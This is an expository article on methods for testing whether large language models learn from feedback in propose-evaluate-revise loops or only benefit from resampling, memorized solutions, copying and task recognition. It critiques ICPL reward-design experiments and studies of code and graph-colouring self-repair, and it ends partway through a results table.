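# Distinguishing learning from feedback and recall of memorized solutions in large language models

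## What counts as learning from feedback, and what else can look like it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and they normally stay fixed once people start using the model. The context is all the text the model has to work from when it produces the next piece, which consists of the prompt supplied by a user or program and whatever the model has written since. Text in the prompt can therefore change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning.

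Many systems now put this ability to work in a loop. The model proposes something, say a program. A test suite, a simulator or a person then evaluates it. A surrounding piece of software writes the attempt and its result into the next prompt, and the model proposes again. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, find this propose, evaluate and revise pattern in systems for combinatorics, chemistry and the tuning of graphics-card code, and they write it as two equations:

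x(k+1) = q(θ, c(k))

c(k+1) = π(c(k), x(k+1), y(k+1))

Here x is a candidate, y the result of evaluating it, c the context, θ the weights, q the model and π the software that assembles the next context. θ has no round number because the weights, and so the way they turn text into a candidate, stay the same throughout. Each result updates a classical optimizer's own parameters, but in the language model's loop it can change only the input text.

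This kind of procedure is a closed loop, because the model receives the results of its earlier attempts before making the next one. Feedback is information about how good those attempts were, such as a score, a test result, a choice between two attempts, or a comment. When the feedback is a numerical reward and the prompt accumulates past attempts and their rewards, the procedure is usually called in-context reinforcement learning.

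Plots of such loops tend to show the best score so far against the number of rounds, so the curve never falls. A rise sometimes reflects learning, but several other processes produce the same curve.

### A causal definition

A model learns from feedback if different feedback would have changed its later behaviour in the appropriate direction. This is a causal claim, so a single run cannot establish it. Testing it requires changing the feedback, keeping the task and earlier attempts the same, and observing what the model does next.

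The clause about direction is needed because many things in a prompt can change a language model's output. Suppose the history holds five programs, of which program 2 passed nine out of ten tests and program 5 passed one. If we swap those two results and ask for a sixth program, a model that had been building on program 2 should now tend to build on program 5. If the sixth program is instead unrelated to either, the feedback had an effect, but hardly anyone would call it learning.

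The words "tend to" also matter, because most systems sample their output with some randomness. The same prompt can produce two different programs, so a single changed answer is weak evidence. The comparison is therefore between output frequencies over many samples under one set of results and under another.

Psychologists have long argued over such definitions. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, sort them into those that require a change in behaviour and those that require a change in the system's internal state. They quote a behavioural definition from De Houwer and Hughes, who define learning as changes in behaviour toward a stimulus that result from regularities in the environment. The causal definition above is also behavioural, for practical reasons. The weights do not change, and for many commercial models an outside experimenter can see only the output. A behavioural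 definition can miss cases where a system has acquired information but does not yet act differently, which Lövdén and colleagues call the problem of behavioural silence.

One could also object to calling this learning because the improvement disappears when the history is removed from the prompt. Readers who reserve "learning" for durable change can substitute "use of feedback", since the experiments are the same.

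### Other ways for the curve to rise

The simplest rival is more tries plus selection of the best. Suppose a model solves a certain task on one try in five, and nothing in the prompt ever changes that. With success rate p = 0.2, the chance that k independent tries all fail is 0.8^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^k:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
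| 2 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 |

The cumulative success rate climbs steeply and then levels off, as people expect a learning curve to do, even though no learning takes place. Each try, including the tenth, has the same one-in-five chance of success.

The test suite picked the best of the ten attempts. Its scores improved the final result through that selection, but the model never received them.

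It is safer to run the extra tries than to calculate their results by putting an average success rate into the formula. Suppose a model solves half the tasks in a benchmark on 40% of tries and never solves the other half. Its average success rate is again 20%, but ten tries now solve about 50% of the tasks instead of 89%. Stopping at the first success can also hide learning, because the tasks left after one round are harder on average than the original set. On this benchmark, second tries at those tasks succeed 15% of the time, so a model that was learning a little could appear not to improve.

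Recall of a memorized solution can also look like learning from feedback. The model's weights may already hold the solution because the training data contained the problem and its answer, or something very close. The presence of test problems or their answers in training data is called contamination. Scores can improve over several attempts even when the model has memorized the solution, because it may produce that solution in only some samples, or its early attempts may fail over trivial formatting errors. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) raised this concern in *ICPL*, where a model wrote reward functions for simulated robots and revised them after people, or a stand-in for people, picked the best and worst results. They explicitly asked whether the model was learning the preferences or reproducing a reward function from its training data.

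Copying is a less obvious process that can look like learning from feedback. A model shown earlier attempts tends to produce similar ones, and a light edit of a good program is often a good program. Many loops show the model only the best attempts so far. Scores can then keep rising even if the model ignores them, because the software discards the bad variants and the model keeps varying the good ones. Copying can also make later attempts worse. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that showing a model failed attempts can pull later ones toward similar errors, even when the prompt labels the failures as wrong.

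Recognizing the kind of task can also look like learning from feedback. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate task recognition from task learning. They study classification, where the prompt contains example inputs with their labels. Task learning depends on how the inputs and labels are paired, but a model that only recognizes the task would predict equally well if they were unpaired. For example, film reviews and the labels "positive" and "negative" are enough to elicit a skill the model already acquired in training.

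The same thing can happen with feedback. A model can tell from a history of attempts that scores run from 0 to 100, that answers are short, and that the task is to tune some numbers. It may do much better with that information, even if it doesn't use the fact that attempt 3 scored 71 and attempt 4 scored 12.

### Four arms

An experimenter can distinguish these by running the loop in four versions, or arms. All four use the same model, task description, number of attempts and rule for choosing the final answer, but they differ in what else the prompt contains.

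| Arm | Prompt holds the task and... | Difference | Name of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no history | | |
| B | earlier attempts, without scores | B − A | exposure effect |
| C | earlier attempts, with shuffled scores | C − B | effect of adding score-like text |
| D | earlier attempts, with true scores | D − C | information effect |

Arm A uses blind resampling, drawing every attempt afresh from the original prompt. An open-loop control is any arm with the same number of attempts and the same selection of the best, but with no feedback shown to the model, so arms A and B both qualify. Arm C uses real scores but reassigns them at random among the attempts, which preserves their overall distribution. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compares each arm with the next in a similar series, which has a bare notice of failure in place of arms B and C.

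The differences add up:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

An invented example shows why the split is useful. A single try solves 30% of tasks, and the arms end at 60% for A, 52% for B, 55% for C and 66% for D. D beats a single try by 36 points, but it would be wrong to credit feedback with all of them, because 30 come from trying again. D beats blind resampling (A) by only 6 points, which combine a loss of 8 from exposure to old attempts (A to B), a gain of 3 from score-like text (B to C) and a gain of 11 from true information (C to D). The net figure understates the value of the feedback because showing the old attempts cancels most of the gain.

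Any comparison with arm A controls for the effects of extra tries and selection, since A has just as many tries and the same selector. It also controls for any recall that the bare task description can trigger, because A runs on the same weights. Copying affects B − A but is roughly constant across B, C and D. Recognizing the kind of task affects B − A through the attempts and C − B through the scores. It does not affect D − C, because those arms differ only in how attempts and scores are paired, and task recognition, as Pan and colleagues define it, does not use the pairing.

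So D − C is the figure to look for, though it is not as clean as the table makes it appear.

Shuffled scores still show a model whether anything has worked yet and how high scores go. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) similarly note that comparing their own control, which preserved overall progress, with blind resampling mixes the effect of the surrounding prompt with that of coarse feedback. Any gain from the general level of the scores is therefore included in C − B and not in D − C.

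Shuffled scores can also bias the comparison in the opposite direction by misleading the model. A model that takes them seriously will build on a bad attempt that was given a good score, and arm C will then fall below arm B. D − C then includes the harm of false information as well as the benefit of true information. Reporting D − B as well guards against this, as does using placebo feedback, which looks like feedback but carries no information about the attempt, such as an identical "not correct yet" after every try. In general, the information effect is the difference between true feedback and any matched but uninformative feedback, of which shuffled scores are one example.

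Shuffling the scores may change little when the history is short. On average, one score stays in its original position however many attempts there are, and with two attempts, half of all shuffles change nothing. Requiring every score to move fixes this, but with two attempts it always reverses the scores.

Information can leak into arm B too. If the loop stops at the first success, a request for another attempt reveals that the last one failed. If the software displays only the top attempts, the selection reveals which ones scored well. Arm B needs a fixed number of rounds, or at least the same reply after right and wrong answers, and a rule for displaying attempts that doesn't depend on their scores.

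Running the arms for many rounds creates a last difficulty. By round five, arm D has accumulated better attempts than arm C because its earlier rounds went better, so the final gap includes everything that followed from good early choices. That gap fairly measures how much feedback helps the whole procedure. To test whether the scores drove a single decision, the experimenter freezes a history at some point, changes only the scores, and asks the model again for the next attempt.

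### Feedback that is deliberately wrong

Counterfactual feedback is feedback deliberately changed from the truth to see whether the model's behaviour follows it. One kind is shuffled feedback. Another is reversed feedback, which marks good attempts as bad and bad ones as good.

Reversing the marks is the sharpest test of the definition's direction clause. A model that follows its feedback should then get steadily worse by the true measure, whereas extra tries, recall and recognition give no reason to expect a decline, because none of them depends on which attempt received which mark. If a model keeps improving under reversed marks, its improvement comes from something other than following them.

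A capable model may disregard marks that make no sense, such as full marks for a program that plainly crashes. This is sensible behavior, but under a strict reading of the definition it counts as failing to follow the feedback. Reversed feedback is therefore easiest to interpret when the task gives the model no independent way to check the marks.

### Why a small response does not prove that learning is absent

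If arms D and C end up level, or the model's choices barely change when the scores do, the model may be ignoring feedback. Or it may have started with a strong prior, a firm tendency toward some answer that it acquired in training.

A standard piece of probability shows how large this effect can be. A Beta(a, b) distribution describes uncertainty about a success rate. It behaves much like a record of a past successes and b past failures, and its mean is a/(a + b). After s new successes and f new failures the mean becomes

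(a + s)/(a + b + s + f)

Suppose two learners are judging whether a method works. One starts with a Beta(90, 10) prior, which has an expected success rate of 0.9. The other starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate as equally likely and has a mean of 0.5. Both then see the method fail five times in a row. The confident learner's estimate falls to 90/105, or about 0.857, while the other's falls to 1/7, or about 0.143.

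Both learners saw the same evidence and applied the same rule correctly, yet the confident learner's estimate fell by 0.04 and the open-minded learner's by 0.36. If each keeps using the method while its estimated success rate is above one half, the open-minded learner abandons it and the confident one continues. It would take eighty straight failures to bring the confident learner's estimate down to 0.5. That learner's estimate has changed, but an observer who records only choices can't see the change, which is an example of the behavioural silence described by Lövdén and colleagues.

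Language models are not known to use Beta distributions, but the same lesson applies to them. Five rounds of feedback on a familiar task may be too few to change a model's choice, even if the model is learning. Researchers can provide a longer history of feedback, choose a task on which the model has no strong leaning, or record the probability of each option instead of the option chosen. Arm A also helps because it shows what the model does before any feedback, which gives some idea of how strong the leaning is.

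If someone claims that a model learns from feedback but attributes every flat result to a strong prior, the claim is no longer testable. To make it testable, they need to say how much feedback would change the model's behavior, and then provide that much.

Ordinary noise adds to the uncertainty. When the confidence interval around D − C includes zero, the experiment has failed to detect a benefit, but Liang and colleagues stress that this does not establish that the two arms are equivalent. To argue for equivalence, a researcher has to specify in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and then show that the whole interval lies inside that margin.

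### A stored answer and the knowledge needed to read feedback

A model can rely on knowledge from training and still learn from feedback. It needs some knowledge of Python to use an error message about line 12, and some idea of what walking involves to use the comment that a simulated robot drags its left leg. Redko and colleagues classify all of this as prior knowledge, because the weights alone determine how the model turns the context into the next candidate. Similarly, a student who learns from a teacher's written corrections relies on already being able to read.

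A model that appears to learn from feedback may instead be recalling a stored answer. Changing the feedback distinguishes the two, because a stored answer stays the same regardless of the feedback. A model that uses general knowledge to work out a repair from the error message will give different answers when the feedback changes.

The four arms do not resolve an intermediate case, in which training has left several stored solutions and true feedback helps the model retrieve the right one. For instance, a failed test that reveals the expected output might be enough to identify a well-known exercise. Arm D then beats arm C, and the causal definition is satisfied, since other feedback would have led the model to retrieve another solution. But this result shows only that the model used the feedback to identify the problem, not that it could have built a solution it had not stored. Pan and colleagues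 concede something similar about their own distinction, since models that appear to learn a new mapping may be tracing it back to concepts from training, which would be an advanced sort of recognition.

Changing the feedback cannot show whether a model is recalling a memorized solution, so researchers change the task. A perturbed task is a familiar task altered so that the usual solution no longer works or is no longer the best one. A new environment is a game, language or set of rules made up for the experiment, for which the training data should contain no solution. Researchers still need to compare different feedback conditions in both cases, because a model can solve an unfamiliar problem by guessing repeatedly without using the feedback.

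## Reward functions written from human preferences: the open-loop control

In reinforcement learning, a simulated robot tries out movements and gradually learns to repeat those that earn the most reward. The reward function, the code that scores the robot's behavior at each instant, is hard to write well. Preference-based reinforcement learning avoids this problem by asking people which of two videos they prefer and fitting a reward model to their answers. Because that model starts with no information about the task, it needs many answers. Yu and colleagues cite more than 10,000 comparisons for a robot that only has to press a button.

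Their own method, In-Context Preference Learning (ICPL), instead has a language model write the reward function. They compared it with an open-loop control, so it is a good case for seeing how much such a control can establish.

ICPL builds on an earlier system, *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a short task description, and asked for 16 reward functions at a time. Software trained a robot on each one, then returned the best function to the model with its true task score and a log of how each component of the reward had changed during training. In an open-loop control, 32 first attempts did worse than two rounds of 16. Removing the component log and leaving only the true scores lowered the average normalized score by 28.6%. Eureka's feedback thus includes the score used to judge its success. ICPL replaces that score with a person's choice.

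### Six functions a round

ICPL runs for N = 5 rounds. In each round, GPT-4 first writes K = 6 reward functions that run without errors. Software trains a robot on each function and renders a video of the result, and a person picks the best and worst videos. The next prompt contains the two matching functions, labelled as the good and bad examples, along with the values their components took during training. It also contains the training records of the best functions from earlier rounds (the reward traces) and a second language model's description of how each round's best function differs from the one before.

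The human effort is measured in queries, each of which is one comparison of two videos. Finding the best of K videos takes K − 1 comparisons, and finding the worst of the rest takes K − 2, which makes 2K − 3 per round. At the end the person compares the N winners with each other, which takes N − 1 more:

Q = N(2K − 3) + (N − 1) = (K − 1) × 2N − 1

With K = 6 and N = 5, Q is 49 comparisons. Only 36 of them can affect what GPT-4 writes, since it writes nothing after the fifth round. Picking a best and a worst from six has 30 possible outcomes, or about 4.9 bits, so the choices from the first four rounds give the model less than 20 bits in total. Everything else in the prompts comes from the simulator, the earlier code or the instructions.

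In most experiments, Yu and colleagues used a software proxy instead of a person. It looked up the true task scores and labeled the highest-scoring function best and the lowest-scoring one worst, but left the scores out of the prompt.

### The same number of functions with no feedback

The control, OpenLoop, samples K × N = 30 functions from the original prompt and keeps the best. This is blind resampling, arm A in the scheme above. The table gives the results on the five tasks where volunteers later replaced the proxy, with the standard deviation over five experiments in brackets.

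| Task | OpenLoop | ICPL, proxy | ICPL, volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (run forward) | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| ShadowHand (turn an object) | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| Humanoid (run) | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| AllegroHand (turn an object) | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |
| Quadcopter (hover at a point) | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |

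The paper's main result is that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer queries than older preference-based methods, but OpenLoop's scores show that most of this advantage comes from what GPT-4 already knew about writing reward functions. OpenLoop, which has no preferences in its prompts, reached 9.48 on ShadowHand, while the best older method reached only 0.32 after 15,000 queries. OpenLoop also beat every older method at every query budget on Humanoid, AllegroHand, Quadcopter and two other tasks, and it tied with the strongest of them on Ant.

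GPT-4 needed no feedback on some tasks. Every method, including OpenLoop, scored 499 on balancing a pole on a cart and on keeping a ball on a table, and OpenLoop scored 0.9999 on opening a cabinet, where 1 is complete success. Feedback had no room to improve these results. It is hard to say whether GPT-4 remembered a solution or found the tasks easy. Ma and colleagues argue that it was unlikely to know much about these benchmarks, which became public around or after its training cutoff of September 2021. That is reasonable for the benchmark code, but balancing a pole on a cart is a textbook exercise that is decades older. The comparison with OpenLoop controls for recall in either case.

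Yu and colleagues write that OpenLoop performs the worst of all their conditions, and conclude that ICPL does not rely solely on lucky guesses or memorized functions. Their table supports that ranking on only three of the nine tasks (Ant, ShadowHand and Quadcopter). Two tasks are ties. On the other four, at least one version of ICPL with parts of its feedback removed scored below OpenLoop; on the cabinet task, for example, one scored 0.51.

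The scores are also a poor guide to the result to expect from a single run, because each is the highest value within a training run, then the highest among six functions, then among five rounds, then among five whole experiments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 version of the paper, calling it "best-of-N style selection".

Although the spreads overlap, the experiments with feedback (ICPL) averaged higher than those without it (OpenLoop) on Ant and ShadowHand. The reported scores are the highest of five experiments, and the highest of five numbers always lies between 0.44 and 2 standard deviations above their mean. On Ant, the ICPL experiments therefore averaged at least 12.04 − 2 × 1.69 = 8.7, while the OpenLoop experiments averaged at most 9.35 − 0.44 × 2.35 = 8.3. The same calculation for ShadowHand gives at least 9.5 for ICPL and at most 8.4 for OpenLoop. These bounds assume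 the worst case for ICPL. If the results follow a bell curve, the ICPL and OpenLoop averages are closer to 10.1 and 6.6 on Ant, and 11.0 and 6.6 on ShadowHand. Reporting maxima favours the method with the wider spread, which is OpenLoop on both tasks.

So the loop probably helps on these two tasks, although each arm had only five experiments and the two tasks stand out partly because they showed the largest gains. The same calculation is inconclusive for Humanoid and AllegroHand. On AllegroHand, the gap is 1.15 and OpenLoop's standard deviation is 7.91.

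A second result supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues plot the score for each round on Ant and ShadowHand, averaged over experiments, and it rises. Extra tries cannot explain the rise, because each round's score is the best of six new functions rather than the best so far, so blind resampling would produce a flat line on average.

### Volunteers in place of the proxy

Real people can misjudge a video, so their preferences are a harder test. Yu and colleagues left out the three tasks that GPT-4 had solved without feedback. They also left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because nobody could tell from a video whether it was following them. Five volunteers worked on the remaining five tasks.

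ICPL with volunteers scored above OpenLoop on all five tasks, but the margin was about 1% on Humanoid and AllegroHand. The 2026 version gives an average improvement over OpenLoop of 27.4% with the proxy and 18.4% with volunteers. Quadcopter, with an improvement of 55.4%, contributes far more to the volunteers' average than any other task, and without it the average is 8.7%. The Quadcopter score is the negative of the distance from the target, and it improved by 0.023, with a standard deviation of around 0.3.

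The volunteers' runs used GPT-4o, but the OpenLoop figures they are compared with come from the older GPT-4 version used in the proxy runs, so some of the improvement may be due to GPT-4o writing better reward functions. Another difference works against ICPL, because the volunteers' scores are those of the videos they chose, which did not always have the highest true score.

In the first round on Humanoid, the six robots had true scores of 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. One volunteer chose the robot that scored 4.52 instead of the best one, having misjudged the speed of two robots that ran in slightly different directions. The volunteer passed over the best robot again in the fourth round, but the chosen robot's score still rose from 4.52 to 6.98 over the five rounds. The loop may tolerate mild errors in the preferences, or it may not depend on the preferences very much, and we can't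 tell which from this run.

### What else is in the prompt

OpenLoop is arm A and ICPL is arm D, with no intermediate arms. The difference between them therefore includes the effects of seeing earlier code, the training records and the instructions, as well as any effect of the preferences.

The instructions in ICPL's feedback prompt could matter on their own. They say that if a reward component's value hardly changes during training, the robot is failing to optimize it, and the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping it. They also say that a component much larger than the others needs rescaling. A programmer could follow this advice without knowing which robot anyone preferred, and it appears only in the feedback prompt, which OpenLoop never uses.

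The published examples look much like that kind of adjustment. In one Humanoid run with the proxy, the best score in each round rose from 5.80 to 8.23. Over the first four rounds, GPT-4 raised the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.8 and adjusted two penalties. In the fifth, it lowered the speed weight to 0.7 and added a term for staying upright. The task description already said to run as fast as possible, so GPT-4 did not need anyone's choices to infer that speed was wanted.

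Yu and colleagues did test some of these ingredients by removing them. Removing the reward traces, the code differences and the bad example together gave scores of 11.97 on Ant and 13.66 on ShadowHand, about the same as the full method. Removing only the reward traces gave 10.50 and 10.77. Removing more information is unlikely to do less harm, so chance probably explains much of the variation among these versions.

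Still, the result without the bad example is hard to reconcile with the claim that GPT-4 learns preferences. ICPL's stated aim is for the model to compare the functions in its context and infer a reward that better explains the choices. Without the bad example, each prompt held only the chosen function and its component values, so the model had nothing to compare it against, yet the score did not drop on the two tasks with the clearest gains.

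A simpler explanation is that the software carries the best function forward and GPT-4 edits a copy of it. The prompt tells GPT-4 to modify the good example and not to build on the bad one.

The comparison with Eureka fits this explanation. Yu and colleagues reran Eureka with six functions per round and got 10.86 (0.85) on Ant and 11.53 (1.38) on ShadowHand, no better than ICPL. They take this as evidence that ICPL is effective, since Eureka's prompt includes the true scores. But the proxy chooses its best function by the same true score, so in both methods the model works from the round's highest-scoring function. If most of the improvement comes from carrying that function forward, including its score in the prompt would add little.

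### The missing arm

No arm of the experiment shuffled or reversed the preferences, though one would be easy to add. In each round, the software would ignore the choice, draw two of the six functions at random, and label one good and the other bad. The training records, code differences and advice would stay in the prompt, and the final result would still be the function with the highest true score among all 30. Later experiments on gene screens scramble outcomes similarly.

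If the random version also reached about 12 on Ant, the gain over OpenLoop would come from the records, the advice and repeated editing, with no measurable contribution from the preferences. If it scored only about 9, the preferences would be responsible for the gain. Reversing the preferences would be a stronger test, because GPT-4 would then have to build on the worst code from every round.

Even a clear drop would have two possible explanations, because a random choice changes both the function GPT-4 starts from and the information in the labels. To separate them, the experimenter would need to remove the instruction about which function to modify, keep the rest of the history fixed, and swap only the words "good" and "bad". If the new functions take on the features of whichever example is labeled good, GPT-4 is using the preference itself.

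In the nine benchmark tasks, the description states the goal, and the preferences mostly reflect how well each robot achieved it. A more demanding test would use a preference that the description leaves out. For example, the prompt might ask only for an ant that runs, while the proxy always prefers ants that keep their bodies close to the ground. If the reward function began to favor a low body, that would be good evidence that the model had learned the preference, especially if it favored a high body when the proxy's preference was reversed.

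Yu and colleagues softened some of their wording between the 2025 and 2026 versions. They dropped the phrase "native preference-learning capabilities", which the 2025 abstract had used to describe language models. They also stopped asking whether the model was "actually performing preference learning" and now ask whether reward functions can improve via preference feedback, which the experiments come closer to answering. However, they still say in the 2026 version that their ablations confirm a gain from preference-driven refinement. The ablations don't confirm this, because they lack a control with shuffled preferences.

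### A humanoid that jumps

GPT-4 is least likely to have had a stored answer for the last task. Yu and colleagues created a new environment with the description "to make humanoid jump like a real human". The environment had no standard reward function, and there is no obvious way to measure whether a jump looks human.

Most of the reward functions GPT-4 wrote led to a "leg-lift jump", in which the robot raises one leg and pushes off with the other. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off.

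This looks like a person steering the system toward something it would not have found alone, but the code makes that less clear. From the first round to the fifth, the reward function has the same four terms: upward movement, sideways drift, contact force on the legs, and the position of the leg joints. GPT-4 changed how sharply each term responds but added nothing about using both legs together or crouching. According to a comment in the code, the joint term encourages movement away from the neutral position, but the formula gives the largest reward when the joints average zero, which is neutral. In the fifth round, GPT-4 rewrote the term so that bending any leg joint lowers its value.

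So GPT-4 did not turn the volunteer's preference into an explicit reward for bent legs. The new jump may have come from the changed balance among the reward terms, or from differences between training runs, with the volunteer picking the robots that happened to move more naturally. Training several robots on each saved function would show how often each function produces the two-legged jump.

To compare the result with OpenLoop, Yu and colleagues ran five open-loop experiments of 36 reward functions each, and one volunteer chose the best video. Twenty other people then watched that video and one from ICPL in random order, and 17 of them preferred ICPL's. If viewers had no preference, the chance of a result at least that lopsided in ICPL's favour would be about 1 in 800. The vote is good evidence that people prefer this ICPL video to this OpenLoop video.

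The vote is weak evidence about the methods, because all twenty people judged the same pair of videos. Another run of ICPL might have produced a leg-lift jump, and another run of OpenLoop might have produced a two-legged one. Adding voters would not account for this variation between runs. Five videos from independent runs of each method would make 25 pairs, and spreading the same twenty people over those pairs would give a much better estimate of how often ICPL wins.

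It also matters who decides what counts as a human-like jump. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two raters judged robot videos, and their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task but only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. The study is small, but whether a robot jumps "like a real human" is a judgement of naturalness, and a single volunteer guided ICPL's robot.

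### Later controls

Later work has made several of the missing comparisons, but with automatic feedback rather than human preferences. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied agents in small grid worlds, with tasks such as finding a key and opening a door. After short training runs, software diagnosed what was wrong with the reward function and a language model revised it. On one task, success rose from 31.2% with a single attempt to 86.7% with revision.

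That evidence for feedback is weaker than it looks because the revision prompt also contained general advice about common failures. A control with the advice but no live diagnosis recovered much of the gain. Wang and colleagues then added the same interface description and advice to the single-attempt prompt and tested three models on two tasks. None of the six differences between revision and the single attempt was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Drawing four functions within the same training budget was also competitive with revising one. ICPL's feedback prompt has the same weakness because it combines the preferences with advice about rescaling components.

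*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) found a large gap between a closed loop and independent samples. In this study, a language model designs both the reward function and the set of observations the agent receives. Thirty independent samples per task, the same number as in ICPL's control, averaged success rates of 2.1% and 0.8% on two grid-world tasks, where the loop reached 97% and 76%. On two robot tasks, the samples averaged 21.5% and 10.9%, against 55% and 67% for the loop. Even the best of the thirty samples fell well short of the loop on all four tasks, so extra tries clearly can't account for the gaps. The results may differ from ICPL's because of the tasks. Independent samples rarely succeed here, whereas GPT-4 could write a decent reward for a running ant at the first attempt. But this study again compares arm A with the whole loop, so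 it does not isolate the effect of the information in the scores.

Other systems use preferences mainly to choose which reward functions to keep. In *REvolve* (2024), human feedback supplies the fitness scores for an evolutionary search in which GPT-4 mutates and combines reward functions. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a racing-game system in which a vision-language model compares every pair of trained drivers. The system stores these preferences and, in later rounds, discards reward functions that conflict with them before using those functions for training. Preferences can improve such a system's results even if the model writing the code learns nothing from them.

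*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the widest comparison so far, evaluates six published methods on the same tasks with the same training budgets and tests 30 design choices one at a time. Only four clearly helped, including ranking the candidates by true task success and summarizing the feedback. Gains also shrank over the rounds, probably because later rounds mostly adjust coefficients, as in ICPL's published examples.

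Two methods in that benchmark differ only in the signal that ranks the candidates. One uses a vision-language model's rating of how far the robot completed the task, and the other uses the benchmark's own reward. The method using the benchmark's reward came first overall, and the one using the model's rating came second. A third version that ranks the candidates at random would measure how much the ranking contributes. Random ranking would also give ICPL the control condition it lacks.

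## Code repair with uninformative feedback

The control that ICPL lacked is easy to run when a model writes ordinary programs, because software can test a program in seconds and the experimenter decides how much of the result the model sees. In self-repair, a language model writes a program and software runs it against a set of tests. If a test fails, the model gets its program back with the test output, for example that the program returned 7 instead of 9, and tries again. Coding agents, which let a model edit files and run commands, may repeat this cycle many times on one task.

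The fair baseline is again blind resampling. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) ask whether the model would have had a better chance of success if it had used the same budget to write more programs from the original prompt.

The budget can be a number of attempts or an amount of text. Counting attempts gives each method the same number of chances, but a repair usually uses more text than a fresh program because its prompt also includes the failed program and the test output, and the model may write an explanation before the new code. Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, so counting tokens accounts for this extra text. If every attempt adds the same amount of text and the prompt keeps the whole history, the model reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of text over ten rounds of repair,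 compared with 10 for resampling.

### Early comparisons with fresh attempts

Olausson and colleagues measured the budget in attempts in their main analysis and in tokens in a second one, and the overall trends were similar. If a model writes n programs and then r repairs of each, the fair comparison is with n + nr fresh programs. On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of interview and contest questions, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many programs and repaired each one few times. Ten programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. The largest gain for GPT-4 in any setup was 8%.

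Better comments made a much bigger difference. Sixteen programmers commented on 40 of GPT-4's failed programs, and GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each comment. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the programmers' comments and 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's own. The failed programs and the number of attempts were the same for both, so the difference must come from the comments. GPT-4's comments were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. GPT-4 could evidently use good feedback, though it was also using some of the programmers' knowledge of how to solve the problem. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats the precision of feedback as a design choice. It cites FLARE, which uses a small diagnostic model to mark the most suspicious lines before the main model revises the code.

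Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*. They asked GPT-4 to color the points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a color. They generated 100 small graphs at random, which made memorized answers unlikely. Software checked each coloring. If it was wrong, they told GPT-4 only that it was wrong, or also showed it one or all of the faulty connections.

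GPT-4 solved 16% of the graphs on its first try and close to 40% within 15 rounds of criticism, and the amount of detail made no significant difference. Fifteen separate answers to the original prompt, with the same software picking out any correct one, also solved 40%. Correct colorings were already among GPT-4's likely answers, and the checker found them. (Putting the 16% average into the formula for independent tries would have predicted 93%.)

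GPT-4 responded to the criticism. When the checker named a faulty connection, its next answer gave that connection's ends different colors 94% of the time. The figure was also 94% when the checker falsely reported a correct connection as faulty, and Stechly and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 follows advice blindly. That conclusion is uncertain because the ends of a correct connection already have different colors. Unless the count required a change of color, answers that left those colors unchanged would also have counted toward the 94%.

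*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) extended the comparison to other tasks. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In Blocksworld, it plans moves to stack blocks in a required order. Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems that the model solved.

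| Task | First try | Told only "wrong" | Shown first error | Shown all errors | 15 fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph coloring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The paper concludes that, in general, the information in critiques matters less than earlier work had claimed. Three of the rows fit that conclusion, but Blocksworld does not. There, naming the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, a gap very unlikely to be chance on 100 problems, while even 25 fresh tries solved only 72%. The benefit disappeared when the names were disguised. One explanation is that GPT-4 needed its ordinary knowledge of blocks and stacking to turn an error report into a better plan.

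### A bare notice of failure as the placebo

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong is already a kind of placebo, and Verma applied the idea to code. Verma tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, in versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights (1.5B, 3B and 7B). Each version attempted each of the 378 short Python tasks in the MBPP+ benchmark once. It then got up to eight retries at each failed task in each of four conditions, all with the same random sampling. The table gives the fraction of tasks solved by the end.

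| What the retry prompt adds to the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only, no retries | 0.566 | 0.598 | 0.709 |
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 0.749 | 0.778 | 0.820 |
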